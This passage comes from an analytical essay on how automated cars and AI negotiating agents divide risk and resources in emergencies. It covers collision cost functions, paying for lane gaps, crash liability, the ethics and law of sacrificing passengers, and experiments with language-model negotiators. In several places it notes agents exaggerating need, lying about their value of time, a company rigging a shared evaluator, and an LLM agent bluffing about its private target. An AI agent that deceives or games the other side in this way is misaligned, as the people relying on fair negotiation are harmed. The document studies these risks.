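They also gave collisions between cooperating cars a somewhat lower weight than collisions with human-driven ones, and said they had not tried to justify any ethical rule. Suppose the weight were half. A car that had to hit one of two stationary cars would then choose to hit a cooperating car at 14 m/s, which scores 98, over a human-driven one at 10 m/s, which scores 100, even though the first crash has almost twice the energy. Owners who join the scheme have arguably accepted some risk that bystanders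 have not. But the lower weight makes cooperating cars more likely to be hit, which gives owners a good reason not to join.

Each car also broadcasts how much it needs help, calculated as 1 minus the cost of its desired path divided by the cost of its planned path. If a car plans to brake at a cost of 200 but wants to swerve at a cost of 10, the result is 0.95, and other cars give its desired path a high priority. If the costs are 20 and 18, the result is 0.1. This directs help to the car that needs it most, provided that no car exaggerates its need.

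The method could also fail when two cars were in equal positions. In one test, cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road each faced an obstacle, with a single gap between them. Each planned to brake, detected that the other was braking, aimed for the gap, detected the conflict and planned to brake again. Starting one car 5 m ahead solved the problem, but smaller differences sometimes did not. Wartnaby and Bellan suggest adding a little randomness and making cars slower to abandon a plan. A fixed tie-break like the one aircraft use would be simpler.

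The project also tested its technology on real cars. *MuCCA*, a UK government announcement, reports that two vehicles cooperating by radio steered round a stationary car without human help at Bruntingthorpe Proving Ground in Leicestershire, and calls this a world first. Connected Places Catapult, one of the partners, says that equipped cars also completed replicas of real motorway scenarios on test tracks. These staged demonstrations show that the radios, planning and steering can work together, but not how often they would fail in traffic. They may not have tested the cost function above, because Wartnaby and Bellan had left moving their method to the project's cars for future work.

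The idea of sharing two paths came from an earlier European project, TransAID. A study by the European standards body ETSI (2024) includes TransAID's proposed message format among its examples. Later trials have covered more ordinary manoeuvres, including those in *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) and *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026).

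### Paying for a gap

A car could also offer money. In the "pay to change lanes" model, Lin and colleagues value each car's time and let the cars trade gaps. In their example, A's time is worth $10 an hour, and changing lanes would save it 2.26 seconds, or 0.62 cents. B's time is worth $25 an hour, and keeping its speed saves 0.34 seconds, or 0.23 cents. These are the payoffs in cents, with A's first:

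| | B keeps its speed | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A changes lanes** | crash | 0.62, 0 |
| **A stays** | 0, 0.23 | 0, 0 |

The best total is 0.62, so A should change lanes. The model splits this equally, which means that A pays B 0.31 cents.

Without payments, the model uses the Nash solution, with both cars slowing down as the fallback outcome. If A changes lanes with probability *p*, the product of the gains is 0.62*p* × 0.23(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/2 whatever the two amounts are. The cars in effect toss a coin, and the average total gain falls from 0.62 to about 0.43 cents.

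The flaw in this payment is that when A gets the gap, it always pays half its own gain, regardless of B's cost. If the delay cost B 0.5 cents, B would still receive only 0.31 cents and would do better to refuse. This happens because the model treats a crash as the fallback outcome. But if the talks failed, A would probably stay in its lane, leaving B with 0.23 cents. Splitting the gain over that outcome gives a payment of about 0.43 cents in the original example, and B never loses by agreeing.

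The same assumption lets A charge B. In the model, if B values its speed more than A values the gap, B keeps its speed and pays A to stay where it is. A driver could then make money by repeatedly requesting gaps without wanting any. Lin and colleagues recognise that cars might game the system.

In the simulations, both groups of drivers gained on balance. Those whose time was worth $25 an hour mostly paid and travelled faster, while those at $10 mostly earned money and lost time. In another test, a few "VIP" cars cut their travel time by about 10–35% in moderate to very heavy congestion when their time was valued at up to $60 an hour. Values above $40 added little because these cars could not pay the car in front to move.

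Lying about the value of time did not seem to help drivers in heavy traffic, but Lin and colleagues tested only drivers who swapped one value for the other. A smaller lie can help in a single meeting. If A knew B's cost and claimed its own time was worth $4 an hour, it would still get the gap and pay only 0.13 cents.

### Could the rich buy safety?

Lin and colleagues limit their model to optional lane changes and write that safety "cannot (and should not) be traded". When only time is at stake, the case for payment is fairly strong. A driver who lets a richer one pass gets money instead of nothing and can refuse a low offer. Richer drivers still gain more priority, since the same sum matters less to them, but ordinary toll lanes have the same effect.

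However, a gap provides safety as well as time, because B has less room to brake when A moves in. Zhao and colleagues' distinction between negotiable and forbidden areas deals with this well. B could sell the negotiable area but not the forbidden one, so its passengers would keep a safe distance however much A offered.

Compensation is a much weaker reply in a collision emergency. If the higher bidder avoided the crash, a rich owner could pay to save a bumper while a passenger in a poorer owner's car broke a leg. Nobody in the second car would have had time to consider the offer, and money could not undo the injury. The reply does justify repaying whoever yields for lost time or a damaged wheel, as long as the owners settle the bill afterwards, as ship and cargo owners do, and the payment doesn't influence who yields.

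### Sharing the cost of a crash

Liability rules also affect what companies do before an emergency, since a company that expects to pay for crashes has more reason to buy good sensors. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model a lawmaker who sets the rule, a manufacturer that then chooses how careful its automated cars are, and human drivers who respond. When an automated car and a human driver crash, the human's share of the loss is

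*s*_H = *k* · *c*_A/(*k* · *c*_A + *c*_H),

where *c*_A and *c*_H are the care taken by the automated car and the human, and *k* is the standard of care expected of humans divided by that expected of automated cars. If both take equal care and *k* = 1, each side pays half. With *k* = 0.2, the human pays one sixth, and with *k* = 5, five sixths.

Di and colleagues found that drivers became less careful as automated cars became more careful, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. With *k* fixed at 1, the manufacturer improved its sensors until about 70% of cars were automated, and drivers relied on those cars to avoid them. The drivers' reduced care cancelled only part of the benefit, since the overall crash rate still fell as automated cars became more common.

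Changing *k* shifts care between automated cars and human drivers. At *k* = 0.2, automated cars took great care and humans took little, while at *k* = 5, humans had to be more careful. Once more than half the cars were automated, the value of *k* with the lowest social cost was below 1, so the manufacturer faced the stricter standard. Below that point, the best rule allowed slightly more crashes than *k* = 1, because social cost includes the cost of being careful. These thresholds depend on invented cost functions, so the direction of the effects is more useful than the exact percentages.

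The model has only one manufacturer, which pays the whole loss when two of its cars collide. With two companies and equal standards, the same formula would make the first company's share of the loss *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Extra care would then help a company by reducing crashes and by shifting part of the loss to its rival. If the companies start out equally careful, these incentives together lead to the right level of care only when 1% more care by one company reduces the expected loss by 0.5%. Both companies spend too little on care if it is more effective than that, and too much, partly to avoid blame, if it is less effective.

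A formula for sharing crash losses also doesn't compensate the owner of a car that prevents a crash. If B swerves for A and damages a wheel on the kerb, B's owner needs a separate right to reimbursement. Häfner and colleagues note that lawyers still have to work out liability when one car acts solely on messages from another. They compare this with automated parking in Germany, where the infrastructure operator is liable if it directs a car into an accident. But B, unlike a car directed by a parking system, is free to refuse, so A's owner could argue that B chose to take the risk.

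### On the road in 2026

Negotiated manoeuvres are still mostly confined to standards, simulations and trials. The American protocol is more than three years old, but in January 2026 *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* described work on the European standard as ongoing. Carmakers have gone further with simple radio warnings, especially in China, according to Häfner and colleagues. A warning about a traffic jam can help a human driver even if few other cars have radios, while a negotiated manoeuvre requires every car involved to have the right software.

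The system is hard to introduce while few cars have it. If one car in 20 has the software, a neighbouring car will be able to respond to a request for help only 5% of the time. If two neighbours need to move, the chance that both can respond is 1 in 400. Häfner and colleagues suggest that carmakers could install the equipment early and switch it on by a software update once enough cars have it. Security is another obstacle, because a digital certificate can prove that a message came from a genuine car, but not that the car will do what it has announced.

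Robotaxi companies could probably start sooner, since a few of them control many of a city's automated cars and can update a whole fleet at once. With intent messages alone, the taxis stuck in Austin could have signaled which of them was about to reverse.

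## What an agent may give up on behalf of its principal

A grocer can be compensated later for a load of bread its robot tips, but a person who is killed cannot be. When a shared emergency endangers people, the agent needs some authority to give up a person's safety, or to refuse to, as well as a way to decide which principal should bear the loss.

An agent could put its own principal first, minimize total harm, or treat everyone at risk equally. The law rules out some choices whichever aim a company prefers.

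### Two cars and four pedestrians

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, imagine four pedestrians stuck on a four-lane highway with two self-driving cars, A and B, heading towards them. Neither car can stop, but each can pull left, go straight or pull right into a bus. The table shows which vehicles' occupants die, though a crash kills only some of the people on a bus.

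| | B goes left | B goes straight | B goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | pedestrians | cars A and B | car B, bus 2 |
| **A goes straight** | cars A and B | pedestrians | car B, bus 2 |
| **A goes right** | car A, bus 1 | car A, bus 1 | both cars, both buses |

Naumov and Yew write a dilemma as

[*C* : *X*]ₛ,

where *C* is the group of agents making the decision, *X* is a list of outcomes and *s* is the most that each agent will sacrifice. The group faces this dilemma if every plan it could choose guarantees at least one outcome on the list, and no shorter version of the list would cover every plan.

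If A decides alone, it chooses between two outcomes. Turning right guarantees deaths in A and bus 1. If A does anything else, the only guarantee is that one of three things will happen, depending on B's choice: the pedestrians die, the cars collide, or B hits bus 2. B faces the same dilemma with the cars and buses swapped. If the cars decide together, they face a single dilemma with four outcomes: deaths among the pedestrians, in both cars, in A and bus 1, or in B and bus 2.

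Cooperation therefore makes the choice more deliberate. By cooperating, the cars can choose between killing the pedestrians and having A collide with B, which A could not do alone, and so can the people who program them.

The limit *s* represents a maker's policy on how many extra deaths an action may cause, meaning the number of people it is certain to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If four actions would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, they cause 0, 4, 0 and 2 extra deaths. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that its cars should first save the people inside them. The model represents this policy by counting only deaths inside the car and setting *s* to zero. Mercedes later retracted the suggestion, saying that German law did not allow a decision in favour of one person and against another.

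If A follows this policy, it cannot turn right, but it can go left or straight because neither is certain to kill its passengers. If both cars follow it individually, they can still jointly choose between hitting the pedestrians and hitting each other. But if the policy applies to their joint plan, it also rules out the collision, and the pedestrians are certain to die. Naumov and Yew think the manager meant the policy to apply to each car. Otherwise, a fleet might sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes.

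Communication can be very bad for the pedestrians here. If both cars avoided the buses and chose between left and straight at random, they would collide half the time, sparing the pedestrians. Two loyal cars that can talk would always avoid each other. They have nothing to bargain over, since each only needs to know which way the other is going. Their passengers' interests conflict with those of the pedestrians, who have no agent.

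An agreement to collide would also be hard to keep, because each car gains by breaking its promise. Suppose each car carries one person and hitting a bus would kill three people in total. The collision would then cause the fewest deaths, two. But if A goes left and B has promised to go straight, B can save its own passenger by going left too. The promise to yield on the bridge needed little trust because a robot that broke it would wreck itself.

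### Loyalty and what buyers want

An agent has ordinary reasons to be loyal to its principal. Passengers trust a car with their safety, and its maker or operator has taken their money. A car can also usually predict what will happen to its passengers better than what will happen to anyone else. The Mercedes manager's argument relied partly on this difference in certainty.

Another argument is that people may not buy a car that would sacrifice its passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

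Participants were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them both. Another group divided 100 points among several algorithms. The self-sacrificing algorithm received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars, and 33 as a choice for the participants' own cars.

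A law could stop owners from leaving the sacrifice to others, but it might also put people off automated cars. The median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would save five more people. If the law reduced the use of these cars by just 1%, it would lead to ten deaths while saving five people.

The surveys are weak evidence of what people would buy. Participants imagined certain death in a car they could not yet buy, whereas a real buyer would face a tiny risk and might care more about overall safety. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these attitudes might not last. Robotaxis also change the question, because a fleet operator chooses the software and a passenger may never ask about it.

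Later studies have mostly been about what is right instead of what people would buy. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people drove in virtual reality and could sometimes sacrifice themselves. They generally spared as many people as possible, although nobody was in real danger. The Moral Machine, an online experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018), collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. People tended to favour saving more lives, but they also tended to favour saving younger people, which German rules forbid a car to do.

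### Least harm and equal risk

Minimising total harm, which seems the obvious alternative to loyalty, needs some limits. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or cause a rockslide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars. The driver should let the rocks fall, however much the cars are worth, because small losses to many people do not add up to a reason to maim someone.

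The policy can also have bad effects over time. A car that had to hit one of two others would usually do less harm by hitting the sturdier one. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, objects that this would penalise people for buying safe cars and might discourage them from doing so. The harm weights in the braking example could have the same effect if they depended on how well each car protects its passengers.

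Unlimited loyalty has much worse results. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes a bus with a driver and 30 passengers that swerves into an automated car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car keeps going, there is a 90% chance that the bus will go over the edge and kill everyone on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A loyal car would keep going, causing about 28 deaths on average to spare its occupant that 10% risk.

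Berkey proposes sharing the risks of the road equally unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as reducing total harm. A rule that reduces total harm will usually share the risks equally too, since most people don't know which position they will be in when an emergency happens. An exception is someone who always drives along a road in the same direction, and so is always in the lane that the rule puts at risk.

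Berkey also worries that if richer people get automated cars first and those cars always protect their occupants, the remaining danger will fall mainly on people who cannot afford one. Large SUVs already have a similar effect, which Berkey finds troubling too. A better objection to Berkey's view is that even these automated cars might make everyone safer than human drivers do. Berkey accepts that they would be better than no automated cars, but thinks companies could persuade people to buy fairer ones by explaining how safe they are.

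Berkey argues that no company should be the first to sell cars that always favour their occupants, but that once one does, it is probably permissible for its competitors to do the same. A single company could therefore release all its rivals from the duty not to sell such cars, so a legal requirement would be more reliable than goodwill.

Kauppinen asks instead who created the danger. In one example, a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine with its user. The user is not to blame, but chose an activity that can endanger others, while the sunbather did not. Kauppinen therefore thinks the user should bear more of the risk. Since the user's responsibility is slight, the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering the user rather than the sunbather.

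Kauppinen argues that even if a human driver need not steer into a ravine to save a stranger, an agent acting for the driver is not exempt in the same way. The programmer is a third party and does not inherit the driver's permission to put their own life first. Programming the car in advance also exposes the user to only a tiny chance of dying, while the driver at the ravine faces near-certain death. I find this distinction persuasive for a car and a pedestrian, but it does little to resolve a conflict between two cars, because both users chose to travel by car.

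### German and European rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for Germany's transport minister, sets out 20 rules. These bear most directly on an agent's choices:

- *Property*: a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- *Personal features*: a car must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
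- *Uninvolved parties*: people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.
- *Numbers*: a car must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The Commission addresses the apparent contradiction in the rule on numbers by distinguishing between setting a policy and choosing a victim. Before an emergency, nobody knows who will be hurt, so a policy that reduces the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest, including that of its eventual victims. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But the Commission rejects killing one person to save several in an actual emergency.

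That distinction is hard to apply to software, because a programmer writes the policy beforehand and the car carries it out once the victims are known. The Commission also could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger. It thought saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but called for more research. Naumov and Yew go further than the Commission by modeling the German approach as always choosing the fewest deaths.

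The Commission held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, so protecting oneself does not automatically have lower priority. But a driver must not sacrifice someone uninvolved. In the highway case, this counts against hitting the pedestrians but does not clearly require the cars to hit each other.

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made some of these principles law. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) explains that the act gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether a car may consider the number of lives at stake, or whether it may treat a jaywalker differently from someone obeying the law.

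European Union rules from 2022, published on EUR-Lex, limit loyalty more directly by forbidding a fully automated vehicle to prioritize the lives of people inside it over those of people outside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed other parts of these rules but kept this requirement. A car that always put its passengers first would therefore break EU law, whether it acted alone or with others.

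This also removes much of the reason for bargaining over lives. If A and B must both weigh everyone equally, they have the same goal and only have to coordinate. But the rule still allows a car to favour outsiders. Two cars that each favoured the other's passengers might both swerve off the road when only one needed to.

### Killing out of necessity

Necessity allowed the *Reynolds* to damage a dock as long as the ship's owner paid for it. Courts have been much more reluctant to accept necessity as a defence for killing. Santoni de Sio discusses *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two starving, shipwrecked sailors killed a third for food. They had reason to think he would soon die anyway, but an English court convicted them of murder. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

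In 2000, an English court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although this would certainly kill one of them. The stronger twin had a 94% chance of surviving the operation, and without it, both would probably have died within six months. The weaker twin's dependence threatened the stronger one, and the court heard from experts before approving the operation in advance. A car crash will rarely meet these conditions. In the highway case, the people on the buses are in no danger unless a car turns into them, so the ruling would not justify hitting a bus.

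A company also cannot rely on panic as an excuse. The law sometimes excuses a person who acts wrongly under extreme pressure, but the people who program an agent decide calmly and in advance. They need a justification instead, which makes the act lawful. But other people may not forcibly prevent a lawful act, so if hitting B were justified for A, it might be unlawful for a third car to push A off course to save B's passengers.

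*United States v. Holmes* (1842) concerned agents with duties to the people at risk. After a ship hit an iceberg, its crew threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that the boat needed enough crew to navigate, but that any other sailors had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense.

Santoni de Sio applies this to automated buses, whose operator should not protect its own staff at the passengers' expense. But the people in the lifeboat were all crew or passengers, whereas a road accident can involve strangers. A company's contract with its passengers cannot cancel its duty not to injure people outside the vehicle. Santoni de Sio thinks this duty is probably strict enough to require a car to kill its passengers if that were the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Yet he also says that carmakers should not program cars to sacrifice passengers,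 because carmakers have a duty to their clients. He proposes designing cars and roads so that this choice hardly ever arises, which leaves programmers without an instruction for the cases where it does.

The judge in *Holmes* also said that the crew might have had a defence if they had drawn lots to choose the victims. It is unclear whether this was an accurate statement of the law. His remark also doesn't settle whether everyone must consent to the draw, or what happens to someone who refuses. Two cars could draw lots in a fraction of a second, but both questions would still need answers.

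### Tossing a coin or saving the greater number

Fairness might require a lottery when lives are at stake, whereas in the bargaining examples a lottery was only a way to break a deadlock. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who each need a fifth of it. He would toss a coin, because each person stands to lose one life and nobody suffers the loss of five. He also argued that if the one person owned the drug, they could take it without wronging the others.

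Derek Parfit replied to Taurek in 1978 that your permission to save yourself does not show that a stranger may ignore how many people could be saved. An agent's position is between that of the person at risk and that of a stranger, so Taurek's argument applies to it only if it inherits its principal's permission. Kauppinen denies that it does.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed another reply. If one person is in danger on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person is added to one side and the coin still decides, that person's life has made no difference to the decision, although it matters as much as the others. Critics such as Michael Otsuka object that this argument still adds lives together, since it compares two people as a group with one person. A compromise is to draw one of the six names and save that person and anyone else the same action would save.

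| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin toss** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| **Draw a name** | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |
| **Save the greater number** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a 50% chance of surviving under the coin toss, 72% if a name is drawn and 83% if the greater number is saved. This gives people a good reason to agree beforehand to save the greater number, provided that they are not always in the same position when emergencies happen. A motorcyclist who always rides alone would nearly always be on the smaller side, and could reasonably ask for a lottery.

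But Taurek was writing about whom to rescue. As Santoni de Sio points out, any rescue is better than none, whereas a car that steers towards someone kills them. It may therefore be right to save the greater number when everyone is already in danger, and still be wrong for a car to steer into a bus.

A random choice also does not free the programmer from responsibility. In Naumov and Yew's logic, an agent that must kill Alice or Bob no longer faces a dilemma if it can choose an action that leaves the victim to chance. The agent has then not consciously chosen between them, but somebody still decided to give each of them half the risk.

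### What a principal can agree to

A principal can authorise the loss of property fairly easily. In ordinary commercial law, an agent's concession binds the principal if the principal authorised the agent to make it, or led the other side to believe so. Courts have also let a ship's master sell cargo in an emergency when nobody could reach the cargo's owner. Software is not a legal person, so a company that deploys a robot should agree beforehand to be bound by the robot's promises.

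The grocer should agree on how much its robot may give up and how the grocer will get the money back. If the robot promises to dump the bread, the grocer cannot later say that a secret limit made the promise void, because the other robot may already have relied on the promise.

Open limits create a different problem, because a principal can use them to gain a bargaining advantage. In the unequal bridge case, B's principal could set a limit just below the value of B's load, which would force A to tip its more valuable load. Schelling's representative with fixed instructions has the same advantage. A protocol could prevent this by requiring each principal to authorise its agent to give up any property worth less than what the principal would lose in a wreck.

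Consent justifies much less when lives are at stake. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined railway workers who are assigned their tasks at random and agree in advance that a few of them may be killed in an emergency to save more. The agreement gives each worker a better chance of surviving. Santoni de Sio reports the legal scholar George Christie's objection that a victim's consent does not make murder lawful. To be lawful, the killing would need some other justification, which would make consent unnecessary.

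One possible exception is a contract in which a well-informed user lets the car drive into a wall to avoid hitting others. Santoni de Sio thinks this might be legal because it puts only the person who signs it at risk, but doubts that anyone would sign.

Even if someone did sign, the signature would not cover a child in the back seat or a friend getting a lift. A taxi company, like a bus driver, can reasonably make its passengers wait while another car passes. But it has no right to trade away their physical safety, even if it owns the car and is the agent's principal.

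Kauppinen's argument about responsibility does not cover all these passengers either, because it applies only to people who freely chose the risky activity and had a reasonable alternative. That excludes a small child and perhaps a patient on the way to hospital. But a car that tried to make exceptions for them would probably have to infer from age or health who had a choice, and European rules forbid it to weight lives by such characteristics.

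For people who never agreed, the authority would have to come from public law. Santoni de Sio would prefer an elected body to decide, and that body's decision could be tested against the German Commission's condition that a policy reduce everyone's risk. Suppose two loyal cars would leave each passenger with a 10% chance of dying in a certain kind of emergency, while a common rule would put a 12% risk on one passenger and none on the other. Someone equally likely to be in either car would face a 6% risk under the rule. But someone who was always in the car the rule put at risk would face 12%, and could fairly object that the rule had made their journeys more dangerous for other people's benefit.

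## Language models that negotiate for different sides

Even after two companies decide what their agents may give up, the agents must settle who gives up what. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, already bargain over contracts. Walmart uses them to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). In principle, two such models could also discuss whose load goes into the canal. Researchers have tested language models on sharing a road, driving past one another and trading goods, mostly in settings where a failed negotiation does little damage.

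### Two models share a road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google language model, bargain over road space. One copy represented all the automated cars on the road and the other all the human-driven ones, so the experiment resembles two fleets dividing up lanes more than two cars about to collide.

In each round, each agent chose a private target and a public claim, which it sent to the other agent with a message. If the two claims added up to no more than the whole road, each side got what it had claimed. Otherwise the agents tried again, for up to five rounds, and each extra round cut the value of the result by 10%. If they still disagreed after the fifth, each side got a share of the road in proportion to its share of the traffic.

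Zhou and colleagues varied the mix of traffic, each agent's aims and whether the agents received facts about traffic, such as the longer gaps that human drivers need. They ran 1,080 trials in all. These are the results with the traffic facts supplied, from 135 trials in each row:

| Agents told to be fair | Trials with agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither (both aggressive)** | 32% | 3.77 |
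| **Human-driven cars' agent only** | 55% | 2.82 |
| **Automated cars' agent only** | 84% | 1.77 |
| **Both** | 99% | 1.10 |

Further rounds rarely helped the aggressive pairs agree. The averages imply that their 43 agreements took 49 rounds in total, so at least 37 came in the first round. The other 92 pairs used all five rounds without agreeing. In one of those trials, the automated side lowered its claim from 85% of the road to 65% while the human-driven side raised its claim from 30% to 50%, and the two claims totaled 115% in every round. The human-driven cars ended up with 22% of the road under the fallback, less than the 35% that the automated side's last claim would have left them.

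Aggressive agents agreed least often when both groups had the same amount of traffic, reaching agreement in 1 of 15 trials (7%), compared with 35% when traffic was unequal. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but the result is plausible because neither side has an obvious reason to accept less than the other. The robots on the bridge were in the same position when their loads were worth the same.

Fair agents had the opposite problem of claiming too little. In 36 of their 134 agreements, they left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed, although the agent that moved second could see the first one's claim and could have taken the rest without hurting anyone. Two robots that left this much room unused might both tip their loads. Still, leaving some road unclaimed lost less value than a long argument. A pair that settled at once on 80% of the road kept 80% of its value, whereas a pair that argued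 for five rounds kept only 66%.

The traffic facts helped pairs of fair agents use more of the road, but when only the human-driven cars' agent was told to be fair, supplying the facts reduced agreement from 70% to 55%. With the facts, that agent considered a larger share fair, citing slow human reactions and the need for safety gaps. Agents told to be fair could still bluff. In one trial between two fair agents, the automated side privately aimed for 65% of the road and publicly claimed 70%.

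Gemma 3 12B is small enough to run on a laptop, so these results do not show what frontier models can do. The fallback also meant that agents lost little by holding out. By the fifth round, an agreement saved nothing, because the fallback divided the whole road at the same discount. An aggressive agent might become more accommodating if failing to agree caused a crash.

### Talking while driving

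In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars discuss in ordinary language who should slow down or go first. Each car broadcasts its planned path. Cars whose paths may conflict form a group and take turns to speak. After each round, an evaluator running on one of the cars summarises what each car has agreed to do. Every car then plans a path to match.

The evaluator scores the plan for consensus, safety and efficiency. For consensus, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether every car is willing to carry out the plan. The safety and efficiency scores come from a formula applied to the planned paths. If a score is too low, the evaluator sends the cars criticism, and they talk again.

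Liu and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator, in ten types of situation where several automated cars had badly conflicting routes. Its success rate was 11% higher than that of existing systems. The system aims for the best total performance of all the cars, as if they were a single company's fleet, so the result is good evidence that conversation can help cars that share a goal.

If the cars had rival owners, the evaluator would be a weak point. It can run on any car in the group, so a company could program its own cars to find "consensus" on whatever plan suited the company. Even an evaluator that nobody had rigged might mistake a remark such as "I can slow down if you need me to" for a promise. The fixed-format manoeuvre messages that carmakers have designed avoid that ambiguity, because a car either sends a confirmation or does not.

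The other difficulty is time. Liu and colleagues describe the delays of language models as long and unstable, so in their design a faster program steers and brakes each car continuously, and the negotiation updates that program's instructions whenever a result is ready. This is sensible for a busy junction, but in a sudden emergency the fast program would probably have to act before the negotiation had produced anything.

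Suppose three cars each send one message and the evaluator then uses a language model twice, to summarise the conversation and to judge consensus. If each of these five steps takes half a second, a round lasts 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s covers 50 m. The emergency with three braking cars was over in about four seconds, and in its harder version an extra 4 m of road would have prevented any crash. Even if each step took a twentieth of a second, the car would cover 5 m during a round.

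Unpredictable delays are a problem too. If one reply in a hundred takes five seconds instead of half a second, a five-step conversation has about a 5% chance of containing a slow one. An emergency protocol has to allow for a slow reply in every conversation, because a car's agent can't predict which ones will have one.

Other emergencies leave more time. At half a second per step, two robots and an evaluator could complete a round in two seconds, which would allow up to 15 rounds before the bridge opened. Satellite operators often have days, so the slowness of language models matters less to them than whether the two models would bargain on equal terms.

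### When one side has the better model

The AI company Anthropic let its employees' agents trade the employees' belongings without a person approving each step. *Project Deal* describes four parallel markets. In two, every agent ran on Opus, a large version of the company's Claude model. The other two mixed Opus with Haiku, a smaller version.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that, on average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. The median price was $12. The same person once sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. According to The Decoder, the people who lost out did not notice. People who don't know that the other side had an advantage can hardly object to an unfair result or ask for a better agent.

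In September 2026, Anthropic followed this with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each offered a book, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

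The employees also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal. The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs, while guessing would match 50%. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and found that the markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they served. But if an agent with this much knowledge had to sacrifice one of two possessions, it would choose the wrong one about two times in five. A principal who expects emergencies should therefore state beforehand what each possession is worth, as a cargo owner does with an invoice.

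*Agentic Interactions* found a larger role for instructions in an experiment where people wrote their own for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Who had designed an agent mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic chose the instructions for its reruns and also varied the model. A principal can lose out by having a weaker model or writing worse instructions, and neither depends on whose load is more valuable.

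*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between models on a larger scale. Five models bargained over 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. For 400 of the products, the buyer's maximum was at least the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both.

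In those cases, the researchers measured each side's share of the gain. If the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100, a price of $90 gives the seller 75% of the $40 gain. OpenAI's o3 took an average of 77% as seller and 47% as buyer, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 58% and 24%. Sellers probably did better because they named the first price. If each deal had a total gain of $100, o3 would average about $19 more per deal than Gemini 2.5 Flash as seller and $23 more as buyer.

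All five models date from 2025, so their ranking is out of date. A later study by Liang and Xu suggests that newer models still differ, but that overall ability does not fully explain the differences.

Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with one another 9,840 times. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knew the demand for the product. Liang and Xu compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after every offer.

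Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. Across companies, a model's maker predicted its share better than its strength did. Google's flagship Gemini took 67% of the gain when buying from other companies' flagships and 48% when selling to them. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% as a seller. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

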